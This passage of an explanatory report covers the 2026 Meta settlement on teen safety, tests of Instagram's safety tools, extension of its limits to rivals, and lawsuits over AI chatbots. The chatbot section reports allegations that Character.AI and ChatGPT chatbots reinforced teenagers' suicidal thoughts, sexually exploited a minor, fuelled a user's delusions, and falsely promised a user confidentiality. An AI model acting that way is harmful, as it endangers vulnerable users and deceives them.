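The states have to keep the full audit reports confidential, and the public gets only a summary. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit whose members have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents won't be able to judge for themselves how well Instagram keeps malicious adults away from their children. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how Meta detects these adults would help them evade it. But Meta could publish the share of teenagers who receive messages from strangers without revealing how its software works.

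Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, went further in Hendrix's *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (2026), calling the deal a Trojan horse that steers regulation towards industry self-regulation. He said it included no real disclosure of harm and, as far as he could see, no monitoring of internal data. He was speaking a day after the announcement and said he had spent only an hour on the text. The auditor's access to raw data counters his point about monitoring, but the confidentiality rule supports the rest of his criticism.

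There is also some doubt about what the auditor will measure. The Alabama Attorney General's Office says the auditor and the states will assess whether Meta introduces the features and whether they work, but the access clause mentions only implementation. An auditor could confirm that every teenager sees a pause after 60 minutes without checking whether any of them then stop using the app. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal needed "effectiveness obligations", with independent measurement of the harm young people experience. The work plan will settle much of this, so the State Committee should argue over it harder than any other document.

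### From a complaint to a court order

If a state thinks Meta has broken a term, it must first give the company notice and 30 days to reply before going to court. A faster process applies to urgent threats. It would presumably cover a software fault that suddenly made a million teenagers' accounts public, but not a slow decline in the accuracy of account matching.

The judgment also prohibits Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's Office. But a state faces a special hurdle before it can enforce this ban in court, which is an odd weakness in a deal that ended a lawsuit about deception. A state would therefore find it easier to act over a missing night block than over an advertisement that exaggerates how well the block works.

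Private individuals and groups can't sue under the agreement, so a researcher who finds that strangers can see new teen accounts has to persuade an attorney general to act, or publish the results and hope that Meta responds.

### What happened under the FTC's orders

Meta has worked under outside assessors before. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. The final order, issued in August 2012, banned further misrepresentations and required a privacy programme and independent assessments every two years for 20 years.

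The accounting firm PwC carried out the early assessments. In its report covering February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Journalists revealed the scale of the leak to the public in 2018. The public could read the assessments only in heavily redacted form.

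In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had repeatedly broken the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. A new order, which took effect in 2020, required the assessor to do its own sampling and testing and prohibited it from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers asserted. The order also required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally.

The stricter assessment found more problems. In May 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme, and it accused the company of breaking its obligations again. One allegation was that flaws in Messenger Kids, an app in which parents approve every contact, had let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta called the proposal a political stunt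 and went to court to stop it.

Seven years passed between the first order and the penalty for breaking it. Under the Meta settlement, problems should come to light sooner, because the auditor reports more often and can contact the states directly. Dozens of attorneys general can also act on a violation, so it is less likely to go unpunished because one agency is busy or has changed its priorities. But the FTC's record gives little reason to expect Meta to accept a finding of breach without a long fight. The 2017 assessment also shows the risk of relying on an auditor who reads policies and interviews managers but does not test the app.

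### The test of 47 Instagram tools

Outsiders can run some tests without Meta's permission. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) examined the safety tools that Meta listed on its website for parents and teenagers. Béjar first tested the tools in March 2025, then tested them again in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University.

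The list had 53 entries. The testers excluded four that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons, leaving 47. They then set up accounts for three kinds of user: a teenager trying to get round the restrictions, a supervising parent, and an adult or teenager who wanted to target a minor. The teen accounts kept every default setting. The researchers tested these accounts immediately and again after two weeks.

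| Rating | Meaning | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow | Reduced harm, with notable limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Green | Worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |

An Instagram safety tool could get a red rating if a tester evaded it in less than three minutes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. For example, adults could message teenagers who did not follow them, although Meta fixed that flaw after the tests. Daily Sabah reports that the tools that worked included muting notifications at night and requiring a parent's approval to change settings.

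Meta rejected the findings. A spokesperson told the BBC that the report "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts to empower parents and protect teens" (*Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*). Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Meta also said some of the tools described as discontinued had become part of newer ones (Quinn, *Instagram Teen Accounts ‘Fail to Protect Children’, Say Campaigners*).

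Given that last objection, the headline figure of 64% is a poor measure of how much protection a teenager has. Meta's list was a collection of announcements, some of them years old, so an abandoned reminder counted as much as a failure to block strangers. The groups behind the report also campaign for stricter laws, though the university researchers do not endorse legislation.

Meta's claim that teenagers see less harmful content than before may well be true, but it does not address the individual failures described in the report. If an adult could message a teenager who didn't follow him, a fall in the average number of unwanted messages does not show that the block worked. The specific failures are the strongest part of the report because anyone could repeat the test.

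### A wider test in 2026

From December 2025 to June 2026, the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of the same two universities, tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The Heat Initiative, a child safety nonprofit, supported the work, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*. The researchers wrote in an article for the Social Science Research Council that they checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it.

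The researchers tested three situations: a young person using the app normally, a teenager trying to get round a feature, and an adult trying to bypass limits on messaging minors. The adult accounts gave their age as 25 or over. A feature failed if it was broken or too hard to find in the settings. According to Egypt Independent, the researchers labelled another nine features "missing" because they tried to trigger them and couldn't.

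Of the 86 features, 51 failed, or about 60%. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* noted that at least half of the features failed on every platform. On Snapchat, adult accounts could find and message teen accounts. The result suggests that Meta's rivals, which have not accepted the settlement's terms, have much the same problem.

The change from 64% to 60% does not show that Instagram improved, because the second figure covers four companies and the researchers counted features that worked but were hard to find as failures. That is a fair way to judge a setting that a teenager must turn on, but it would be less fair for a protection that is on by default, since nobody has to find it.

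### A checklist for judging a safety claim

Companies rarely publish the figures that would show whether a protection works. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) found that platforms' descriptions of their safety features offered little evidence that the features reduce risk. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, compared the risk assessments that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube filed in the EU with internal documents from American lawsuits. It found that the companies already collect and analyse the data needed to judge whether their protections work, but rarely disclose the results.

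A parent, regulator or journalist can ask for five figures. The answers in the table are invented ones from Clipwell, the imaginary video app.

| Figure | Question | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How often does the protection fail in the live app? | "We test every feature before launch." | "Strangers could see 4 of 500 new teen accounts that were set to private." |
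| Exposure rate | How many teenagers still encounter the harm? | "We removed 3 million posts." | "Last week 6% of teen users saw a self-harm video." |
| Default take-up | How many teenagers have the protection on? | "It is available to every family." | "95% of the accounts we class as teenage are private." |
| Override rate | How many people turned it off, and who were they? | "Families stay in control." | "Parents made 5% of those accounts public." |
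| Error rate | How many people are in the wrong age group? | "Our age prediction is highly accurate." | "We class 10% of teen users as adults and 2% of adults as teenagers." |

The number of test accounts matters most when testers find no failures. A single failure disproves a promise that adults can never message teenagers. But if a tester opens ten accounts and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 500 accounts and no failures, the rate is unlikely to exceed 0.6%. New accounts also lack the friends and viewing history of real ones, so testers should use them for several weeks before relying on the results.

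Companies prefer to measure exposure as the share of all views that involve harmful posts, which makes the problem look tiny. If 0.1% of Clipwell's video views are of self-harm material, a teenager who watches 300 short videos a day will see about two such videos a week on average. That average doesn't show whether most teenagers see a couple or a few see dozens, so Clipwell should publish both the share who saw any and the share who saw many. Counts of user reports can't replace these figures, because many teenagers don't report what they see. According to TIME, a separate survey of Instagram's teenage users found that 56% had not reported harmful content or unwanted messages because they were "used to it now".

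How many people use optional safety tools matters more as companies rely more on them. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) describes research that found Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. Data on changes to default settings need to be broken down by age and by who made the change, because a parent's decision to make one account public is different from a design that nudges thousands of teenagers into doing so.

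The figures are most useful together. Clipwell has 2 million teen users and could truthfully advertise that 95% of its teen accounts are private. But it classes 200,000 of those teenagers as adults, so only 1.8 million get the private default. Parents then make 5% of those accounts public, which leaves 1.71 million, and the setting fails on 0.8% of the rest. About 1.7 million teenagers, or 85%, have a private account, and 300,000 do not.

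## Extending the terms to TikTok, YouTube and Snap

The independent auditor can check Meta's apps, but not the other apps a teen opens after Instagram locks her out. A condition called Industry-Wide Adoption is meant to extend the settlement's terms to other companies. It is met if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all become bound by equivalent time limits and age checks. Meta must then tighten its own limits and may owe the states about $5 billion more.

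### Three ways to meet the condition

Bansal and Hendrix list three routes by which a rival's rules can count:

1. **Settlement.** The company accepts a settlement, consent decree or other commitment substantially similar to Meta's.
2. **Statute.** A state or federal law imposes equivalent obligations on it.
3. **Voluntary adoption.** The company adopts the terms itself, and an audit verifies that it complies.

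No American law described so far would be enough to impose the settlement's terms on TikTok, YouTube and Snap. Virginia's one-hour limit covers only under-16s, and a court has blocked it for NetChoice's members. New York's law sets error limits for age checks but does not limit time on the platforms. A legislature could copy the settlement into a statute, but the companies could then challenge it under the First Amendment. A settlement is therefore the most likely way to extend the terms.

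Without the audit requirement, TikTok could announce a one-hour limit and still give teenagers a button to dismiss it. A rival must also match Meta's age checks, because a time limit alone would miss teenagers who pose as adults.

A new app can be added to the list if it works like the existing ones and, for four months in a row, has at least 5 million teen users who spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it. AI chatbots cannot be added. Clipwell, the imaginary video app, has only 2 million teen users. If it grew to 6 million who averaged 40 minutes a day, it could qualify after four months. Industry-Wide Adoption might then lapse until Clipwell accepted equivalent limits, even if the three original rivals were all complying.

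This protects Meta against a newcomer that attracts teenagers by having no time limit. It also gives the states a financial reason to pursue any app that grows quickly.

### What the stricter limits would change

In the second phase, Meta's night block would lengthen from six hours to nine, running from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Each app would have its own cap of 60 minutes a day, replacing the two-hour cap that Facebook and Instagram now share.

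Under the extended terms, Dana could not scroll at 6.40 a.m. on Tuesday because the block would still be on. Instagram would cut her off at 8.35 p.m., after 25 minutes at lunch and 35 in the evening. She would have 30 minutes left on Facebook. The 40-minute video she started at 9.25 p.m. would stop five minutes before the end.

A 60-minute cap on each app would halve the current allowance for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but it would take no daytime use from one who already divides two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook. If all four companies adopted the cap, a teenager could still spend five hours a day on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat combined. Teenagers couldn't get around the night block by switching apps, because it would close every feed at the same time.

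The same terms would also affect the companies differently. If they kept Meta's exemptions, Snapchat users could still message all day. On YouTube, a ten-minute chemistry lesson would count against the allowance, but a 25-minute comedy episode would not.

### Who pays the other $5 billion

The payments also depend on rivals with annual profits above $10 billion owing the states sums comparable to Meta's. Google, which owns YouTube, earns far more than that. Snap's profits have never been near that level, so it may have to accept the limits without making a matching payment. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) puts the matching sum at about $5.3 billion each for Google and TikTok.

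Exhibit B of the agreement divides Meta's money among the participants. Alabama's guaranteed share is $117.3 million, and another $50.6 million depends on the rivals, according to Everett (2026), in *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026*. The calculation is:

- Guaranteed: $117.3 million, about 1% of $12.1 billion.
- Conditional: $50.6 million, about 1% of $5 billion.
- Total: $167.9 million, of which 30% depends on what other companies do.

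If Google and TikTok each paid $5.3 billion and the states divided the money the same way, Alabama would receive roughly another $106 million, about twice its share of Meta's extra payment.

Meta's public summary, an open letter quoted by IAPP, addresses only TikTok and YouTube, so readers could miss that the stricter limits also depend on Snap. Meta may have left Snap out because of the profit threshold, since the summary focuses on which companies would have to pay.

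The reported totals also differ. Meta gives $18 billion, the states give $17.1 billion, and The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn* cites a maximum of $16.68 billion from court papers. The gap between the two lower figures is close to the $459 million that most of the same states received for older claims over Cambridge Analytica, so some totals probably include those claims and others don't.

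### Two clauses that keep the terms alike

The agreement also requires a participating state to offer Meta the same terms if it settles comparable claims against a rival on more favourable ones. If Ohio let YouTube settle with a three-hour limit, for example, Meta could ask Ohio for three hours too, but its limit in Oregon would stay at two.

The second clause favours the states. If Meta accepts stricter terms with one state, the others get them within 30 days. Florida is still suing Meta, and its attorney general accused the settling states of accepting "peanuts". If Florida won a 90-minute limit in a settlement, the limit would also apply to teenagers in the participating states. The clause presumably doesn't extend New Mexico's ban on messages from unconnected adults, because a judge imposed that ban without Meta's agreement.

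Together, the clauses discourage exceptions. An attorney general who gives YouTube a concession has to give it to Meta as well, and Meta has to make any concession to Florida 51 times over. This should keep the terms uniform, but it also makes the remaining cases harder to settle.

### TikTok's settlement with Alabama

TikTok settled with Alabama on 25 September 2026, three days before a trial was due to start in Montgomery. The state had sued TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, in April 2025, alleging that they designed the app to addict children and misrepresented its safety tools. TikTok had already settled with five young people and a Kentucky school district whose cases were heading for trial.

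Much of the agreement closely follows Meta's, though it covers only teenagers in Alabama.

| Term | Meta settlement | TikTok in Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | Two hours on TikTok |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Pauses | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes | The same |
| School hours | No push notifications, with exceptions | Limits on notifications and messaging |
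| Messaging at night | Still available | Restricted |
| Feed | Personalised, with a chronological option | Non-personalised option; Everett calls it the default |
| Cosmetic filters | Banned | Banned |
| Account privacy | Private by default | Private by default |
| Contact with adults | Restrictions on suspicious adults, notices to parents | Limits on finding and messaging minors, notices to parents |

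The most important uncertainty is whether TikTok's teen accounts get a non-personalised feed by default or only as an option. Everett reports that it is the default, which would be a much bigger change than anything Meta accepted. Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, describes it as something teenagers can select. Keller (2026), who annotated both agreements, calls TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" beside Meta's in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*. That would be an odd description of a deal that switched off TikTok's main feed for teenagers, so the optional version is more likely.

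By Keller's reading, TikTok pays $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Alabama's attorney general said the first payment would be at least $100 million. The two payments in Keller's reading add up to $300 million, the maximum that the office gave in CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. With either figure for the first payment, Alabama gets roughly as much from TikTok immediately as Meta guarantees it over ten years.

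Meta pays more if its competitors come under similar rules, whereas TikTok pays Alabama more if other states make their own deals with TikTok within a set period. Alabama's extra $183.8 million therefore depends on decisions by officials in other states. Alabama would gain from persuading Georgia to settle, even if Georgia could get better terms at trial.

### What the Alabama deal could trigger

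TikTok's agreement does not bring about Industry-Wide Adoption. It binds one company in one state, and it sets a two-hour daily limit, while the condition calls for one hour, according to Meta's account as reported in *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’* (Gioino, 2026). If other states signed similar agreements, TikTok would move closer to meeting the condition, but YouTube and Snap would still have to accept similar terms.

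The deal could affect Meta sooner through the first parity clause, because Alabama is one of the states that settled with Meta. If TikTok got more favourable terms than Meta did, Meta could ask Alabama to relax its own terms. Whether TikTok's terms are more favourable may depend on whether the agreements are compared clause by clause or as a whole. TikTok's age checks or content rules might be looser, but it is paying far more. At Alabama's usual 1%, a $5.3 billion payment by TikTok would bring the state about $53 million, less than half of TikTok's first payment.

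### Where the three companies stand

On 28 August, two days after Meta settled, all three rivals were still silent, according to *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* (Swift, 2026). YouTube has since declined to join. TikTok and Snap had still not joined by late November, although TikTok had by then accepted many of the same terms in Alabama.

The states can still put pressure on these companies. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said that TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat each faced state enforcement actions and investigations, and told them, "You're next." Calvert describes the settlement as a way for Google and TikTok to avoid the risk of a later lawsuit by paying now and changing their apps.

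But Meta's rivals have reasons to wait. The appeals over Section 230 could weaken the states' cases. Google would be paying billions to accept limits that Meta designed around its own products. TikTok's Alabama deal suggests that a company can negotiate with one state at a time, at least if it pays the first state generously.

### Do teenagers switch apps?

Meta argues for linking the companies on the grounds that a limit on one app sends teenagers to another. "Because teens move fluidly across dozens of apps, we need an industry-wide solution," its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, told Gioino. The argument also helps Meta in court. Jess Nall, a lawyer who defends technology companies, pointed out that Meta has long said nobody can prove it caused a teenager's distress when the teenager uses several platforms.

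Most teenagers whom Instagram locks out could easily switch to YouTube because they already use it. Even if the two platforms' teenage users in the Pew survey overlapped as little as possible, about five in six Instagram users would also use YouTube.

Evidence is mixed on whether people who leave one platform move to another. In November 2025, federal judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's claim that Meta held a monopoly in social networking, relying partly on evidence that people who lose access to Facebook or Instagram turn to TikTok and YouTube. But in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and participants reported spending less time on other social media too. They watched more television and saw more of their friends and families.

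Those adults had agreed to stop, so they may have been more willing to do something else than a 15-year-old who is locked out. The study also preceded TikTok's rise in the United States. Some teenagers will therefore very likely switch to other apps, but neither source shows how much of the time cut by Meta's cap will move there.

An industry-wide minimum age still depends on effective age checks. Australia's applies to all the largest platforms at once, which should give young users less reason to switch, but weak age checks undermined the law more than movement to unregulated apps did.

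The United States could soon have better evidence. Meta's cap should be running by late February 2027, and YouTube has no equivalent. If the states obtained hourly figures for teenagers' use of YouTube and TikTok before and after that date, they could see whether that use rises once Instagram cuts teenagers off. They should collect the figures before any rival adopts the same limits, because the comparison won't be possible afterwards.

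Switching between apps is a good reason to coordinate the night block, because a teenager who can't sleep will probably try every app on the phone. It is a weaker reason for separate 60-minute caps, because a teenager who reaches one cap can move to the next app even if every company complies.

### Paying states to regulate competitors

Keller objects that Meta is offering state officials "a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors", and she found no precedent for this arrangement. Calvert reports a related criticism, that the settlement is "regulatory capture via litigation". Regulatory capture occurs when a company bends public regulation to its own interests. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, note that the structure could push rivals into the same regime while leaving Meta's core recommendation business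 largely intact.

The states reply that they were already pursuing the whole industry. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) that "this is an industry-wide problem". Alabama sued TikTok 16 months before Meta settled, which at least partly supports the states' reply. The money also goes to the states, not to the officials who negotiate, and Alabama's chief counsel expects TikTok's payment to go into the state's general fund. Meta would pay more and face stricter limits if its rivals joined, so it does not gain from every part of the bargain.

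The 1998 tobacco settlement is a closer precedent than Keller allows, because it gave states a financial reason to impose costs on the signatories' competitors, much as they have now. Gioino describes it as the reverse of Meta's arrangement, because cigarette companies that signed could pay less if they lost market share to companies that hadn't. But a state could protect its payments by passing and enforcing a law that made non-signatories put money into escrow.

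That arrangement led to antitrust lawsuits. US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, even for a good cause. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that a cigarette wholesaler had described a possible violation by the tobacco companies. It still ruled for the companies because antitrust law does not usually punish businesses for seeking government action, and the court held that this protection covered their settlement with the states.

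Meta could make a similar argument about its own settlement. A statute would be safer still, because a company that obeys a valid law has not made a private agreement with its rivals. Voluntary adoption carries the most risk if executives from Meta, TikTok and YouTube agree among themselves on a time limit. Each company could reduce that risk by deciding separately and making no promise to the others.

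Even if the payments are lawful, they could lead the states to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose YouTube offered to turn off recommendations for every teenager but refused a 60-minute cap. An attorney general might reasonably think this would protect teenagers better, but the states could lose Meta's $5 billion by accepting it, because YouTube's terms would not be equivalent to Meta's. The concern that teenagers will switch to rival apps justifies making Meta's stricter limits depend on its rivals, but it does not require making the payments conditional. A future settlement could fix the full sum from the start and leave only the limits conditional.

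## What lawsuits have required of AI chatbot companies

Lawsuits over AI chatbots have not yet produced requirements as detailed as those in the Meta settlement, whose plan for extending its limits to rivals leaves out chatbots. Families have sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI. State attorneys general have also sued or investigated chatbot companies. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the judge set the clearest public rule on chatbots and minors by banning romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with under-18s. Meta says it will appeal.

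### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court that October. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had sexually exploited him and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). The chatbot played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued Google and the founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked at Google and later returned there.

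The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Its lawyers cited earlier suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," they wrote, according to Courthouse News.

On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they could support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

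She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". The Free Speech Center notes that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling therefore left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, although some accounts say she decided that it does not.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman finds the judge's hesitation to call chatbot replies speech baffling, since he takes speech to mean stringing words together. He thinks the real question is who is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Goldman is probably right that the replies are speech, but that alone would not have ended the case, because companies can be liable for some kinds of speech, such as false advertising.

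Strict liability for defects applies only to products, so Conway also had to decide whether an app can be one. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Strict liability could therefore apply to a complaint that the app admitted a 14-year-old without checking his age, but not to a complaint about one cruel reply.

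Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what it does. He adds that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment bars governments from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened the second argument in June 2025 when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, though it did not rule on chatbots.

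The claims against Google also survived. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and that its employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a system's output. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any supplier of an AI model strictly liable for an app someone else builds with it. Such liability would be a heavy burden on suppliers, but it would also give them a reason to demand teen protections from their customers.

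### What the families' settlement requires

On 7 January 2026, a filing in Garcia's case announced a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court closed Garcia's case in October.

The parties have not published any legally required changes to the product. They may have agreed to some privately, but parents and regulators have no published terms to check.

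Character.AI voluntarily stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, before the settlement. The company described this as taking "extraordinary steps", according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026), and told The Record that it had gone "much further than the law requires". The lawsuits and attention from Congress were likely reasons for the change. That September, a mother who had filed an anonymous lawsuit testified to Congress that her autistic teenage son had downloaded the app when its Apple store rating was 12+ (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025).

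The public doesn't know how much the families received, how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost, or whether the ban on teenage chat became a binding promise. Character.AI and the families' law firm later said they would keep working together on youth safety, but their statement gives no measures or dates.

The settlement also ended the case before an appeal court could review Conway's ruling. The ruling was one trial judge's preliminary decision, and other courts are free to ignore it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) therefore probably overstates its significance in saying it confirms that courts are extending the social media reasoning to AI systems.

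### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

The family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

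OpenAI published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and users' access to emergency services. It has since begun to estimate ChatGPT users' ages, though no court ordered it to take either step.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, before one judge in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the claims. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of the cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among them, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Protections that apply only to teen users would therefore not address most of these claims.

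By July, OpenAI and Microsoft faced about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing lawyers to lead the suits, and trials could be years away.

In April 2026, in a case between adults, California judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). His former girlfriend said he was using ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. An order like this can protect someone quickly, but if the suspended user opens a new account, the protection depends on OpenAI recognising him.

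### How the arguments differ from the social media cases

Section 230 applies only to information that someone other than the company provided, such as a user's Instagram post. ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, so OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that someone else provided them.

Character.AI has a somewhat better argument, because its users write characters and publish them for others. If a user designed a character to be abusive, the company could say that the abuse came from that user. But the user writes only the character's description, which the company's model uses to generate the conversation.

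A chatbot company could instead claim the replies as its own speech. This is a more direct claim than a social media platform's argument that arranging other people's posts is expression. But the company would then struggle to argue in later cases that the words came from somebody else, and it could face defamation claims over them. Goldman thinks these risks explain why the defendants in Garcia relied on their users' right to receive speech and avoided saying who the speaker was.

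The plaintiffs also have a problem, because Conway's line between design and expression is harder to apply to chatbots than to social media. A parent can object to Instagram's 2 a.m. notifications without mentioning any post, but in the chatbot cases the replies are usually the main part of the alleged harm. The Raine family's comparison with copyright is a clever way around this, because a court could decide, without judging any particular reply, whether OpenAI had a safeguard available and left it off.

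As in the social media cases, families also have to prove that the product caused the harm. A state that alleges deception can largely avoid that dispute.

### Attorneys general and the FTC

On 8 January 2026, one day after the filing in Garcia's case, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state sued Character Technologies and both founders, alleging that the app had no effective age checks or parental controls and induced young children to disclose personal and emotional information. It also accuses the company of using this data to refine its model and hiding that it did so, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. Kentucky wants money and a court order changing the company's practices.

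Other states have used letters and investigations. In 2025 a coalition of attorneys general told major AI companies to stop their chatbots from having sexually inappropriate conversations with children. That December, 42 attorneys general asked more than a dozen companies for stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or reinforce delusions. Texas opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly offered children deceptive mental health services, according to *AG Chronicles* (2025).

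In September 2025, the FTC began a study by ordering seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. The companies have to answer, but the orders don't require them to change anything. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting a violation. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) suggested in May that these inquiries and Kentucky's suit could signal a new wave of enforcement.

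| Case | Status | Public legal requirement | Company's own changes | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and four related cases | Settled in January 2026 | No published product terms | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Payments and any safety terms |
| Raine and other suits against OpenAI | Pending | None for teen users | OpenAI promised better safeguards and began estimating ages | No settlement announced |
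| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Filed in January 2026; company bankrupt since October | None yet | The same ban on teenage chat, made before the suit | No settlement announced |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Order of August 2026; Meta plans to appeal | No romantic or sexualised chats with under-18s | Not needed for the ban | Nothing about the ban, since the order is public |

### Why the states intervened in the bankruptcy

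Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. Disney made the opening offer of $20 million for some of the assets.

Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court they were concerned about users' conversations. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats include sexual conversations and disclosures about self-harm and eating disorders, some made to characters posing as therapists. The records link each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

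Users had reason to think all this would stay private. The company's privacy policy said it did not sell personal information for money. In a test by two consumer groups, a therapist character told the user that anything they shared "stays just between you and me", according to Jones.

The states were unsuccessful at first. In early November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* that Judge Brendan Shannon would reject their objections to the bidding rules. Rijo (2026) also found, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, that the company's 48-page draft contract for other buyers left out all nine conditions the states had asked for.

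On 14 November the company chose a first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit its use of the data. The company also asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret.

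Forty-two attorneys general objected in late November. They wanted any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data. They also complained that the company had told bidders about safety failures that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or its users.

### What may happen to minors' conversations

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character Technologies values at more than $32 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash and that Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund, owns the bidder. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Shannon was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them around the end of the month.

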